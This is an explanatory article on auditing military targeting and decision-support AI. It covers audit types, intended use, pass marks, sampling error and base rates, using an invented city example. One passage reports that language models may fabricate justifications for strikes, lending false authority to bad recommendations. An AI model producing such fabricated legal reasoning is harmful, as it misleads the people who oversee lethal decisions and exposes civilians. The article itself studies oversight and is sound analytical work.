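# Auditing military decision-support AI for unethical behaviour: what audits can and cannot detect

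## What military decision-support AI is, and what it means to audit it

Military decision-support AI is software that gives armed forces detections, rankings, recommendations or drafts, while a person formally makes the decision. Militaries use it to plan maintenance, move supplies and run wargames. They also use it for targeting, which means choosing what or whom to attack and by what means. Errors in targeting can kill civilians. An audit is a structured check of a system, its use or its effects against stated norms, and it ends in a recorded finding. Auditors of a targeting system check whether it steers soldiers towards attacks that breach the law of armed conflict or the ethical principles its owner has adopted.

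Computer aids for military decisions are decades old. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program follows a fixed formula, so it always returns the same answer for the same inputs, and an inspector can check it by hand. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large collections of data. One example is a network that has learned to identify rocket launchers from many labelled images. An inspector cannot check such a network by hand, and even the makers of these newer systems often struggle to explain how a given input led to a given output.

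### Where the software sits in the targeting process

Targeting doctrine differs between armed forces, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published versions into a four-phase cycle. Commanders set the goals. Staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose suitable weapons. Units carry out the attack. Staff then assess what it achieved. Units use force only in the third phase, but the decision to use it may originate much earlier, and decision-support systems can be used at any point.

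The most familiar task is detecting objects. The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones had filmed far more video than analysts could watch. By 2019, the drones had filmed over 4 million hours in the Middle East. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Maven picks out objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. Auditors can estimate how often Maven is right by checking a sample of its output.

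Other systems fuse data, combining satellite images, phone locations and intercepted communications into one picture. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a person already on a target list arrives at a given place.

Some systems go further and recommend targets, proposing that staff treat a person, object or place as a military target. One method searches for people whose daily movements and contacts resemble those of people analysts already suspect. The US National Security Agency's Skynet program reportedly did this with phone records from Pakistan, giving high scores to suspected couriers for terrorist groups and low scores to civilians. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that such scores were probably only one part of how the agency identified targets. Israel's Gospel system recommends targets from combined intelligence. Its Lavender system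 marks individual people, and its use rests on a sample check that Israeli officers reportedly made beforehand. Many systems also rank their recommendations. Even when every recommendation is correct, the ranking determines which ones staff look at and which they never reach.

Systems can also propose plans, such as which aircraft and which bomb to use. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US company that advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose a munition for a given target. Such a system could easily be extended to draft the legal justification for a strike, though there is little public evidence of this. Nadibaidze and colleagues do list assessing the lawfulness of potential targets among the tasks that decision-makers can give to these systems, and a language model can turn any such assessment into fluent paragraphs. CSET, a Georgetown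 University research centre, warns that language models may fabricate justifications and so make users readier to accept a bad recommendation. This is especially harmful in a legal file, because a later reader will take the text as a sign that somebody thought the case through.

In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun judged that using AI to shape the overall aims of a campaign was more an aspiration than a reality. In a strategy memo of January 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), ordered work on AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

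### How they differ from autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. With a decision-support system, a person interprets the output and decides whether to act. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system produces a false statement, which leads to harm if someone believes it and acts on it.

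The boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is less firm than it sounds. The same US Patriot air-defence missile system can be switched between a manual mode, in which it selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Habit can have the same effect as changing modes. Blanchard and Bruun worry about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and about the speed at which recommendations arrive. Together these can lead an operator to approve every recommendation, which makes the decision-support system an autonomous weapon in practice.

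If the software can cause harm only when a person acts on its output, checking the software alone cannot establish whether using it is safe. An auditor also has to find out whether that person can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

### An invented example

An example, with invented facts and numbers, makes the arithmetic of auditing easier to follow. An army is fighting in a city where most of the residents have stayed. Its decision-support system combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, and each day it recommends 100 buildings, vehicles and storage sites in the city as military targets. Every recommendation comes with a location, an image, a score and a sentence or two of reasons. An intelligence officer reviews the list, and a commander decides what to attack. Over 30 days the system makes 3,000 recommendations. Nobody in the headquarters knows for certain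 how many of the 3,000 objects are military.

### What makes a check an audit

Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity may be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system. They call the audit "ethics-based" because its norms are ethical principles that go beyond what the law requires. An internal team may carry it out, but Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, insist that the team work independently of the day-to-day management of what it audits.

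Armed forces already run several other kinds of check, and it is easy to take one of them for an audit.

Engineers test whether software meets its specification, but an audit also has to question the specification itself. Suppose the specification for the city system counts any building that lorries visit at night as a supply depot. The software could list every bakery in the city and still pass an engineering test, because the fault is in the specification. Mökander and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in safety engineering, trace most serious accidents with automated systems to flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

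Lawyers conduct legal reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the modern law on attacks. The article obliges the treaty's parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It is unsettled whether this duty covers software that only advises. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes respect for these treaties, argues that it does when the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. States have not yet examined the question systematically. Any review that does take place covers only whether a type of equipment is lawful, and a lawful type can still work badly in a particular city.

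Criminal investigators ask whether a particular person committed a crime, which usually requires proving what that person knew or intended. An audit can find a serious fault for which no individual is guilty. It can also find no fault in a system that an officer then deliberately uses to commit a massacre.

### The norms: three rules of law

An audit needs a standard to measure against. For targeting, the firmest part of that standard is the law of armed conflict, particularly three of its rules on the conduct of attacks, which Blanchard and Bruun locate in Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57 of the same protocol. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the ICRC counts the rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty.

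Under the principle of *distinction*, attackers must tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may not target civilians or civilian objects. A building counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so the death toll alone does not show whether an attack was lawful.

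Under the rule of precautions in attack, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

All three rules require somebody to judge a particular situation. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on probabilistic advice erodes that judgement, and they leave the question open. A score of 0.9 for a building describes how closely it resembles others in the data, but that resemblance does not verify what the building is.

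### The norms: defence AI principles

Ethical principles are a less strict part of the standard that audits apply. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists the five that the US military adopted in February 2020: AI is to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Auditing comes under "traceable", which requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures". In 2021 the department confirmed that the principles apply to all its AI, in both combat and office work.

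NATO followed in October 2021 with six principles. One of them, "explainability and traceability", provides for verification and assessment by the alliance or its members. Britain's Ministry of Defence published five principles in June 2022. In explaining the relevant one, "understanding", the ministry accepts that some machine learning cannot be fully explained but says that defence staff must be able to audit either the systems or their outputs.

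These texts are weaker than they first appear, because a system can be auditable without ever being audited. The US wording does not require anyone to carry out an audit, or specify who would do so or how often.

The US record since then supports this. The GAO describes "Responsible AI" as the department's approach to putting the principles into practice. It surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explaining that the tenets rest on a memo and not on a department instruction. Ten projects out of the 378 AI uses that the department reported are too few to yield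 a rate, and Czyz noted that some were at an early stage. The understaffing is harder to excuse, since the division responsible had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's own implementation plan were incomplete by April.

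The principles have become less secure, although the January 2026 memo does not repeal them. The memo lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It asks staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under "Responsible AI", it calls for models without ideological tuning or usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and it orders that all existing AI guidance conform. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that this turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception.

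Mökander and colleagues designed their audit method to work with any coherent set of principles that an organisation adopts, and they acknowledge that an audit is not morally good in itself. An owner can therefore change the result by rewriting the principles. The city system might fail an ethics-based audit one year and pass the next with no change to its code. A ministry cannot revise the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions on its own, so auditors have good reason to keep legal findings separate from findings based on the organisation's principles.

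### Three levels of unethical behaviour

For an audit, unethical behaviour means any output, use or effect of a system that breaches the law of armed conflict or the ethical principles its owner has adopted. The word "behaviour" does not imply that the machine has motives. Unethical behaviour can occur at any of the three levels, and the invented city includes an example of each.

The system's output wrongly lists a bakery as a supply depot. An attack based on that recommendation would strike a civilian object.

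At the level of use, the intelligence officer approves all 100 recommendations without opening the images. Even if all 100 are correct, the officer has skipped the verification that the rule on precautions requires, and the list itself would not show this.

At the level of effects, the headquarters used to find ten targets a day and now attacks dozens. Blanchard and Bruun point out that speed alone can expose civilians to more attacks in a short period, and to attacks launched before anyone discovers that they are there. The protocol's proportionality test compares the harm and the advantage of *an attack*, so a month of lawful attacks may devastate a district without any one of them failing the test. Whether an auditor can call this a breach then depends largely on the owner's principles. The US principle "governable", for instance, includes detecting and avoiding unintended consequences,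 which gives an auditor some basis for a finding, though a limited one.

### Functionality, code and impact audits

Mökander and colleagues distinguish three approaches to auditing, which they regard as complementary.

A functionality audit examines the rationale behind a decision. In the invented city, the auditor would ask why the bakery was on the list. If the reason was the lorries at night, the auditor would then look for other civilian businesses that receive deliveries before dawn.

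A code audit reviews the source code. It could show how the program weighs a phone signal against an image, or whether it fills the list up to 100 on a day when only 60 objects reach the usual score. It reveals much less about the learned part of the system, which depends on millions of numerical weights that no reader can interpret line by line.

An impact audit investigates the types, severity and prevalence of the effects of a system's outputs. The auditor counts damaged buildings and dead and injured civilians, and records the districts where the civilians lived, without examining the software. This can show that harm rose after the system was introduced, but to learn why, the auditor has to look at the system's recommendations and how people acted on them.

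An auditor could complete all three types of audit without meeting the officer with the target list. Mökander and colleagues' definition allows for auditing people and organisational units, but none of the three types is aimed at them. This is a serious gap for decision support, because the bakery is not harmed until somebody approves the strike.

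## How the intended use decides what an audit must test

Auditors cannot test a system until they know what it is for. A system's intended use is the task, users, place and conditions for which its owner approved it, and this determines most of what an auditor measures. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, survey the software that militaries call AI and observe that whether using a system is permissible usually depends far more on the context and the limits on its use than on the system itself. They also warn that a criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another, so an auditor cannot simply reuse one system's list of faults for the next.

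### From a statement of use to a test

Suppose the owner of the system in the invented city states that it "supports situational awareness". An auditor cannot test that statement, because no output could contradict it. A testable statement might be "The software marks military vehicles in daytime drone video of the northern districts, and a trained analyst checks every mark before it reaches the target list."

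The task determines which answers are correct. A mark on a bread van is an error here, though it would be correct for software that counts traffic. The users are trained analysts, so the auditor finds out how many are on duty, what their training covered and how long they have to assess each mark. The place and conditions of use determine which images belong in the test. The auditor could learn little about performance in the northern districts by day from good results on tanks in a desert, or on the same streets at night.

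Next, the auditor asks which kind of error does more harm. In a false alarm, the system flags something staff were not looking for, and in a miss, it fails to flag something it should have. Reducing false alarms usually increases misses, and which is worse depends on what people do with the output. The worse error determines what the auditor measures. The owner should set the pass mark, the value the system has to reach, before the test, because an owner who has seen the results can choose a mark that the system meets. The test cases come last and should include many situations where the more harmful error is likely, even if those situations are rare in ordinary footage.

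### One detector, three uses

A hypothetical detector marks people and vehicles in drone images and scores each mark from 0 to 1. Staff set a threshold, and the software displays only the marks that score above it. In an invented test on 10,000 images, 100 show what the staff are looking for. With the threshold at 0.2, the detector finds 98 of the 100 but also raises false alarms on 900 other images. With the threshold at 0.9, it finds only 60 and raises 3 false alarms. For simplicity, these figures are the same whether staff are looking for people, vehicles in general or military vehicles.

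After an earthquake, rescue coordinators use the detector to look for survivors. A miss may leave somebody to die, while a false alarm takes a coordinator a few seconds to dismiss. At a threshold of 0.2 they have 998 marks to check. At ten seconds each, that is less than three hours of work, or under half an hour for a team of six, so they should choose 0.2. The choice depends on how the coordinators work. If they sent a helicopter to every mark, 900 false alarms would exhaust the crews and lead to deaths too.

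When guards at a military base use the same detector to warn them of approaching vehicles, a miss may let a lorry bomb reach the gate, and a false alarm may lead a nervous guard to fire on a family car. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), a report from an Australian defence workshop, describes how the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking fighter. The ship's computer readouts had correctly shown a civilian flight.

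The base also needs its warnings in time. If the guards need 90 seconds to close the gate, a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour must be marked at least 1.5 kilometres away. The auditor should therefore count missed approaches rather than missed images. At a threshold of 0.9 the detector misses 40 of every 100 images that show a vehicle. But if a vehicle appears in ten images before it reaches the 1.5-kilometre line, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all ten is 0.4 to the power of ten, or about 1 in 10,000. Real misses are not independent, because a car the colour of the road is hard to see in every image. Only staged approaches with real cars can show how often the guards would be warned in time.

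A camera at the base that takes one image a second produces 86,400 a day, nearly all of an empty road. At the false-alarm rates in the test, a threshold of 0.2 would produce almost 8,000 false alarms a day, or one every 11 seconds, and the guards would soon ignore them. A threshold of 0.9 would produce about 26 a day.

In the third use, the detector recommends military vehicles as targets. The harmful error here is the false alarm, because it recommends a civilian object to someone who can order an attack. At a threshold of 0.9, 60 of the 63 marks are correct, a precision (the share of recommendations that are correct) of 95 per cent. At 100 recommendations a day, about five would be wrong.

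Even the 95 per cent holds only where military vehicles appear in one image in every 100, as they did in the test. Where they appear in one image in every 1,000, a set of 10,000 images contains 10 of them. With the same software and threshold, the detector would find 6 and still raise about 3 false alarms, so about a third of its recommendations would be wrong.

A detector can correctly identify an object as a lorry of a model the army uses, even if that lorry is delivering bread. To judge a target recommendation, an auditor therefore has to compare it with what the object was being used for at the time.

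| | Finding survivors | Warning a base | Recommending targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Rescue coordinators | Guards on an eight-hour shift | Intelligence officer and commander |
| Harmful error | A person missed | A vehicle missed or reported late; a false alarm that leads to shooting | A civilian object proposed as military |
| Measure | Share of people found | Share of approaches reported beyond 1.5 km; false alarms per shift | Precision in each district and for each type of object |
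| Pass mark (invented) | 95 of 100 people found | 99 of 100 staged approaches; at most ten false alarms a shift | 98 of 100 correct in every district; no hospital or ambulance marked |
| Test cases | People lying still, in shadow or half under rubble | Dusty cars, motorcycles, fog, a school bus | Bakery lorries, water tankers, ambulances, decoys |

With the threshold at 0.2, the detector passes the survivor test but fails the target test, since only 98 of its 998 marks are right. At 0.9 it fails both. It might pass the base test at 0.9, but still images aren't enough to tell. If the owner approved the detector for rescue work, that would not be evidence that it is fit for targeting, even though the code is identical.

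For some tools used in targeting, the main danger is a missed detection, whereas for target recommendations it is a false one. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a case study that shares its main title with the workshop report, describes Athena AI, an Australian tool that alerts operators to people and objects they are not allowed to attack. It looks for civilians, signs of surrender or injury, and protected symbols. If it misses one, an operator may take the absence of an alert as permission to attack. An auditor who applied the pass mark for target recommendations, which allows very few false detections, would favour a version that flags only the most obvious hospitals.

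### Why the choice of test is an ethical choice

No engineering fact determines how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one survivor. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) argue more generally that an organisation's decisions about an audit's scope, metrics and procedure affect what it finds, and so carry ethical weight of their own. In their view, the ethical principles cannot settle these decisions, because they are too abstract and conflict with each other in particular cases.

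Scope covers the stages of a system's life that auditors examine and the people they consult. If auditors of the city system start only when it is in service, the rule that night-time lorries indicate a supply depot will already be built in. Blanchard and colleagues find the US guidance inconsistent about which stages to audit. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the part of the US Department of Defense that buys commercial technology, recommends planning routine audits during development but discusses running them only in relation to deployment. The department's implementation plan, however, requires a data audit at the design assessment stage.

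Blanchard and colleagues also want a wide range of affected people to help interpret the principles. They concede that secrecy limits this in defence, since people need some information before they can contribute usefully. The limit is severe in targeting, where the people most exposed to a false alarm may live on enemy territory.

The choice of metrics determines whose risk an audit reveals. Suppose that on one day 90 of the city's 100 recommendations are in the northern districts, where 1 is wrong, and 10 are around the harbour, where 3 are wrong. Overall precision is 96 per cent, but precision around the harbour is only 70 per cent. An auditor who reports only the overall figure hides the higher risk to people living around the harbour.

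The procedure includes when the audit happens and whether insiders or outsiders conduct it. Blanchard and colleagues associate checks before use with keeping a system in line with its owner's values, and published assessments after use with transparency and public trust. An armed force that does only one of these gives priority to the aims associated with it.

Some measures are mistakes whatever one's ethics. A detector that marked nothing in the 10,000 images would be 99 per cent accurate, because 9,900 of them are empty, but it would be useless to a rescue team. Engineers can rule out such measures, but someone still has to choose among the rest. Blanchard and colleagues are right that someone must openly take responsibility for that choice and give a reason for it.

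They argue that the strictness of an audit should depend on *risk magnitude*, which combines how likely an ethical harm is with how severe it would be. They contrast software that orders uniforms with AI in weapon systems and nuclear retaliation protocols. Both need accountability, but the uniform software does not need an international forum for complaints.

Severity is fairly easy to judge for targeting. Likelihood is harder, because it depends on the number of decisions as well as the quality of each. If one recommendation in 1,000 led to a wrongful strike, the system could seem safe to an officer who saw it for a day, but the invented city's 3,000 recommendations would lead to about three such strikes. Owners must also estimate the likelihood of harm before the audit to decide how thorough it should be. An owner who guesses too low, by mistake or on purpose, gets a lighter audit, which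 is less likely to reveal the error. For software that recommends targets, it is safer to let severity alone trigger the full audit.

### What numbers miss, and what words miss

Blanchard and colleagues find little discussion of audit methods in defence guidelines. Any preference the guidelines show is for quantitative metrics, including checks on whether the training data represent the real world and how accurate a system is for particular subgroups. They object mainly that such metrics leave out the people and institutions around the software. A principle such as fairness has different implications in different settings, so a single score cannot measure it in all of them. Scores can also hide conflicts between principles. In the invented city, an owner might limit the system to simple rules, which would make its reasons clearer to officers but lower its precision. A report that listed only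 the precision would show the loss but omit the gain in clarity.

People also change their behaviour to satisfy a metric. If headquarters checks how long officers spend on each recommendation, an officer can leave every image open for the required minute while doing something else, and the log will still show that the time requirement was met. Blanchard and colleagues expect an organisation that uses only quantitative metrics to end up with superficial compliance.

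An audit made up only of interviews and written judgements has its own weaknesses. Officers who call the city's recommendations "generally reliable" could be describing a precision of 95 per cent or 66 per cent. Few people can tell the difference from daily experience, particularly if they seldom learn what an object really was. Such an audit is also likely to miss rare errors. Without a figure from before a software update, nobody can show that the update made things worse. An owner can also dispute the wording of a verbal finding more easily than a count of 143 civilian objects among 3,000 recommendations.

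Blanchard and colleagues accept much of this. They regard measurements of performance and robustness as important for predicting what a system will do, which people must be able to do to control it. They recommend a balance of methods and suggest that qualitative evidence can show whether a conflict between principles comes from a misapplied principle or from a real moral dilemma. In the invented city, an auditor would go to the harbour because of the counts, and might learn from the officers there that they stopped opening the images after headquarters doubled the daily quota.

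### Three ways of turning principles into checks

Reading ethical principles seems to change little by itself. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of software engineering students and professional developers in which survey answers did not differ significantly between those who had read a code of ethics and those who had not. Several defence bodies have therefore tried to turn principles into tasks.

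The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) began working on responsible AI (RAI) guidelines in March 2020. According to its *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*, the November 2021 guidelines consist of worksheets with questions that vendors, program managers and other defence staff must address at the planning, development and deployment stages. A DIU technical director, quoted in Vergun's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, presented them as a step-by-step framework for building in fairness, accountability and transparency. The worksheets rightly start by asking staff, at the planning stage, whether they have clearly defined the tasks and identified the end users, stakeholders and responsible mission owners.

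Blanchard and colleagues credit the DIU with avoiding a box-ticking exercise, but they object that it gives no criteria for a good answer. A project team could answer "yes" to the question about defined tasks with only "situational awareness" in mind. They also object that developers and operators, who may have no expertise in ethics, are left to judge what is ethically acceptable. A separate US checklist, the SHIELD assessment in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, comes closer to requiring a pass mark. One of its questions is whether every requirement and statement of concern has a mode of assessment and "benchmarks of success and failure". A team must therefore write down a benchmark, though it could still choose one that is far too low.

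The Australian method came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra with 104 participants from 45 organisations, and its report does not represent official policy. Devitt and colleagues group the issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and they provide a checklist, a risk matrix and a template for an assurance plan. The checklist begins with the intended use, meaning the military context and the type of decision that the AI supports. The matrix lists a named person for each ethical risk and a date for dealing with it. This is an advantage over a list of questions, because an auditor can later ask that person what happened.

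When filling in the matrix, however, the team estimates the risk "to the project objectives" if nobody addresses an ethical issue, so a fault that endangered civilians but not the project could receive a low rating. In the completed example, the issue is unjust bias in an algorithm, and the expected benefit of fixing it is a lower risk to the project, for instance through more support from stakeholders. Contractors must write the assurance plan for riskier programs, those above "a certain threshold" that Devitt and colleagues do not define. Blanchard and colleagues add that the method does not explain how to derive ethical requirements from its five headings.

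The Athena AI project shows how a willing team can use these tools. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions on limited intelligence, and academics, defence scientists and industry reviewed them. Workshops with lawyers, ethicists and human factors experts then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. Roberson and colleagues, several of whom worked on the project, list improved ethical decision-making as one of its core performance indicators. They report no score for it, and much of the testing had yet to be done in 2022. Their account is good evidence that the process is feasible, but only weak evidence that it leads operators to make better decisions.

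The most concrete checks come from an industry white paper, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by HENSOLDT, which makes military sensors, and Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute. It applies five principles (traceability, proportionality, governability, responsibility and reliability) to three scenarios that closely resemble the uses of the imaginary detector: identifying ships from a submarine, protecting a camp, and approving targets in a city.

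In the submarine scenario, the software cannot determine whether a vessel is military. For reliability, it warns that its scores are too close to decide between the labels. For proportionality, the screen shows that one wrong choice could harm the submarine and the other could harm civilians. For traceability, a heat map marks the parts of the image that led to each label, and the system logs every click. The officer zooms in on the part that led to the military label, recognises a whaling harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB also tried a classifier on a photograph of a real whaling ship. It assigned 28 per cent to "training ship", which they treat as a civilian label, and 20 per cent to "patrol boat".

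The warning appears only when the software is unsure. If the classifier had given "patrol boat" 90 per cent, the officer would have seen no warning, and this is the more dangerous error. Devitt and colleagues identify the underlying problem by distinguishing a model's confidence in a label from its confidence that it knows the right label at all. The whaling ship seems to have been missing from the training data, so every label the classifier could choose was wrong. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB claim that asking the user to decide "guarantees" proportionality, but a logged click doesn't prove that the user assessed it.

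None of these methods includes a number like those in the table above. The white paper comes closest, with "adequate" false alarm rates. This is partly unavoidable because, as Blanchard and colleagues note, guidance that covers many uses has to leave out detail about each one. General guidance could still require each system's owner to set a pass mark before testing, record the reason for it and name the person who approved it.

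### The legal review of new weapons

Expected use is also decisive in Article 36 reviews of new weapons, because states must determine whether a weapon's "employment" would be unlawful. This duty begins when a state first studies or develops the weapon. Reviewers normally judge the use that the state expects, and they may find a weapon lawful in open country but not in a crowded city. If they counted every conceivable misuse, they would have to prohibit every weapon, because even an ordinary rifle can be used to kill a prisoner. A vague or wrong statement of expected use therefore leads to a vague or wrong legal conclusion.

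Roberson and colleagues report that these reviews usually come late in acquisition, when the design is hard to change. They propose starting at the design stage, and Athena AI's developers worked with a specialist weapons-review company to prepare for a review. Devitt and colleagues point out that engineers traditionally test a weapon by defining the right response to every anticipated condition, but AI systems that learn face too many combinations of conditions to list. A review of such a system has to test a selection of cases, and the expected use again determines which ones.

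Whether software that only advises should be reviewed is still disputed. The argument for review is that the phrase "means or method of warfare" covers more than "weapon". If an army chooses its targets through a system that proposes 100 a day, the system is arguably part of its method of warfare. The ICRC's test of influence on the use of weapons fits this reading. The argument against is that advisory software does not itself injure anyone, and that influence is a very loose test. Weather forecasts and maps also influence attacks, and no state could review them all.

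A narrower test would require a review only if the owner intends the output to serve as a proposal to attack something. It would cover the detector that recommends targets but not the one that finds earthquake survivors. The base-warning detector would need a review only if its alarms direct the guards' fire as well as close a gate. This test would draw the line in a sensible place, but an owner could avoid a review by describing a targeting system as an aid to "situational awareness". A reviewer would therefore have to compare the stated purpose with what staff actually do with the output.

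## Checking samples of a system's recommendations

To measure whether a system reaches the pass mark its owner has set, auditors most often check a sample of its recommendations. They compare each one with ground truth (independent knowledge of what the person, object or place really was) and report the precision.

In the invented city, the auditors use a random-number generator to pick 300 of the month's 3,000 recommendations. If they chose the cases themselves, they would tend to take those with the clearest images, which the system is also most likely to have got right. Analysts who have not seen the system's scores then work out what each object was. They conclude that 270 of the 300 were military, so the estimated precision is 90 per cent.

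A different sample of 300 would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures this sampling error and equals √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share correct and n the number of cases. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. About 95 in 100 random samples fall within two standard errors of the true value, and a slightly more exact calculation gives a range of about 86 to 93 per cent. So between 210 and 420 of the month's 3,000 recommendations were probably wrong. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many cases. If the pass mark is 98 per cent, as in the earlier table, the auditors don't need a larger sample, because the whole range lies below it.

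### Where the ground truth comes from

This arithmetic holds only if the auditors know the right answer in every case. In a war they usually compare the recommendation with other intelligence, which may contain the same mistake. In February 2026 a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. According to Military Times, sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. An auditor who checked the target against that intelligence would have marked it correct.

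Human reviewers can also be wrong when the software is right. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts an incident from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. During a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. If auditors had used the screeners' judgement as ground truth, they would have counted this detection as a false alarm.

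Analysts cannot settle some cases. Suppose they cannot decide about 40 of the 300 objects, and 234 of the other 260 are military. Precision is 90 per cent if the auditors drop the unsettled cases and 78 per cent if they count them as errors. That choice changes the result by more than the sampling error does, and a report that gives only the 90 per cent figure does not show its effect. There is a legal reason to count unsettled cases as errors. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2024) points out in its analysis of Israel's digital targeting tools. Additional Protocol I has a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools.

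A system's confidence scores are no substitute for ground truth. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 per cent. According to Military Times, Daniel Simpson, the general who disclosed this, blamed the wrong training data. Auditors can still use the scores by grouping sampled objects by score and checking each group against ground truth. Of the objects scored at about 0.9, roughly nine in ten should be military. If only a quarter are, officers should not treat the score as a probability.

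### Faults too rare for the sample

For some faults the owner will want a rate of zero. Suppose the auditors find no hospitals among their 300 recommendations. If one recommendation in every 100 were a hospital, the chance of drawing 300 without seeing any would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The auditors therefore cannot rule out a rate close to 1 per cent, which at 100 recommendations a day would put about one hospital on the list each day. By an approximation called the "rule of three", the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n cases without a fault.

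A fault that occurs once in 1,000 recommendations is even harder to catch. The chance that n cases contain none is 0.999 to the power of n, which falls to 5 per cent only when n reaches about 3,000. The auditors would have to check everything the system produced that month to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault even once. With a sample of 300, their chance of seeing it is about 26 per cent.

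The number of such faults grows with the system's output. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, puts the capacity of the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of Project Maven, at around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 a day, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases would occur five times a day. Auditors also have more cases to sample from, but someone must still establish the ground truth for each case sampled, and faster software does not speed up that work.

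Testing directly for rare, severe faults works better than sampling recommendations. Auditors can run the system on every known hospital, school and water plant in a city and see which ones it recommends as targets. This takes a few hundred cases instead of several thousand, but it works only for faults that somebody has thought of and sites that somebody has recorded.

### Searching a whole population

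The detector in the earlier example became less precise where military vehicles were rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect, and it is severe for software that looks for fighters among all the residents of a territory.

Suppose a million people live in an area and 10,000 of them are fighters. The system flags 90 per cent of the fighters (9,000 people) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 990,000 civilians (9,900 people). Only 48 per cent of the 18,900 people on its list are fighters, even though its owner could truthfully say that it clears 99 per cent of civilians.

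| | 10,000 fighters in a million | 100,000 fighters in a million | Test set: 500 fighters, 500 civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 9,000 | 90,000 | 450 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,900 | 9,000 | 5 |
| Precision | 48% | 91% | 99% |

The software is identical in all three columns. An auditor who tests it on a balanced set of files will report 99 per cent, but the army will use it on a population where most of the people it flags are civilians. To reach 90 per cent precision in the first column, the system could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 1,000.

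Some US planners use the same arithmetic to justify a lower standard of accuracy. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses the argument that the military could tolerate less exact algorithms in a sea war in the Pacific than in a city, because civilian ships would have had time to leave. If the area is empty of civilians, almost every detection is a warship. Auditors would have to check that the civilian ships had left before accepting the lower standard.

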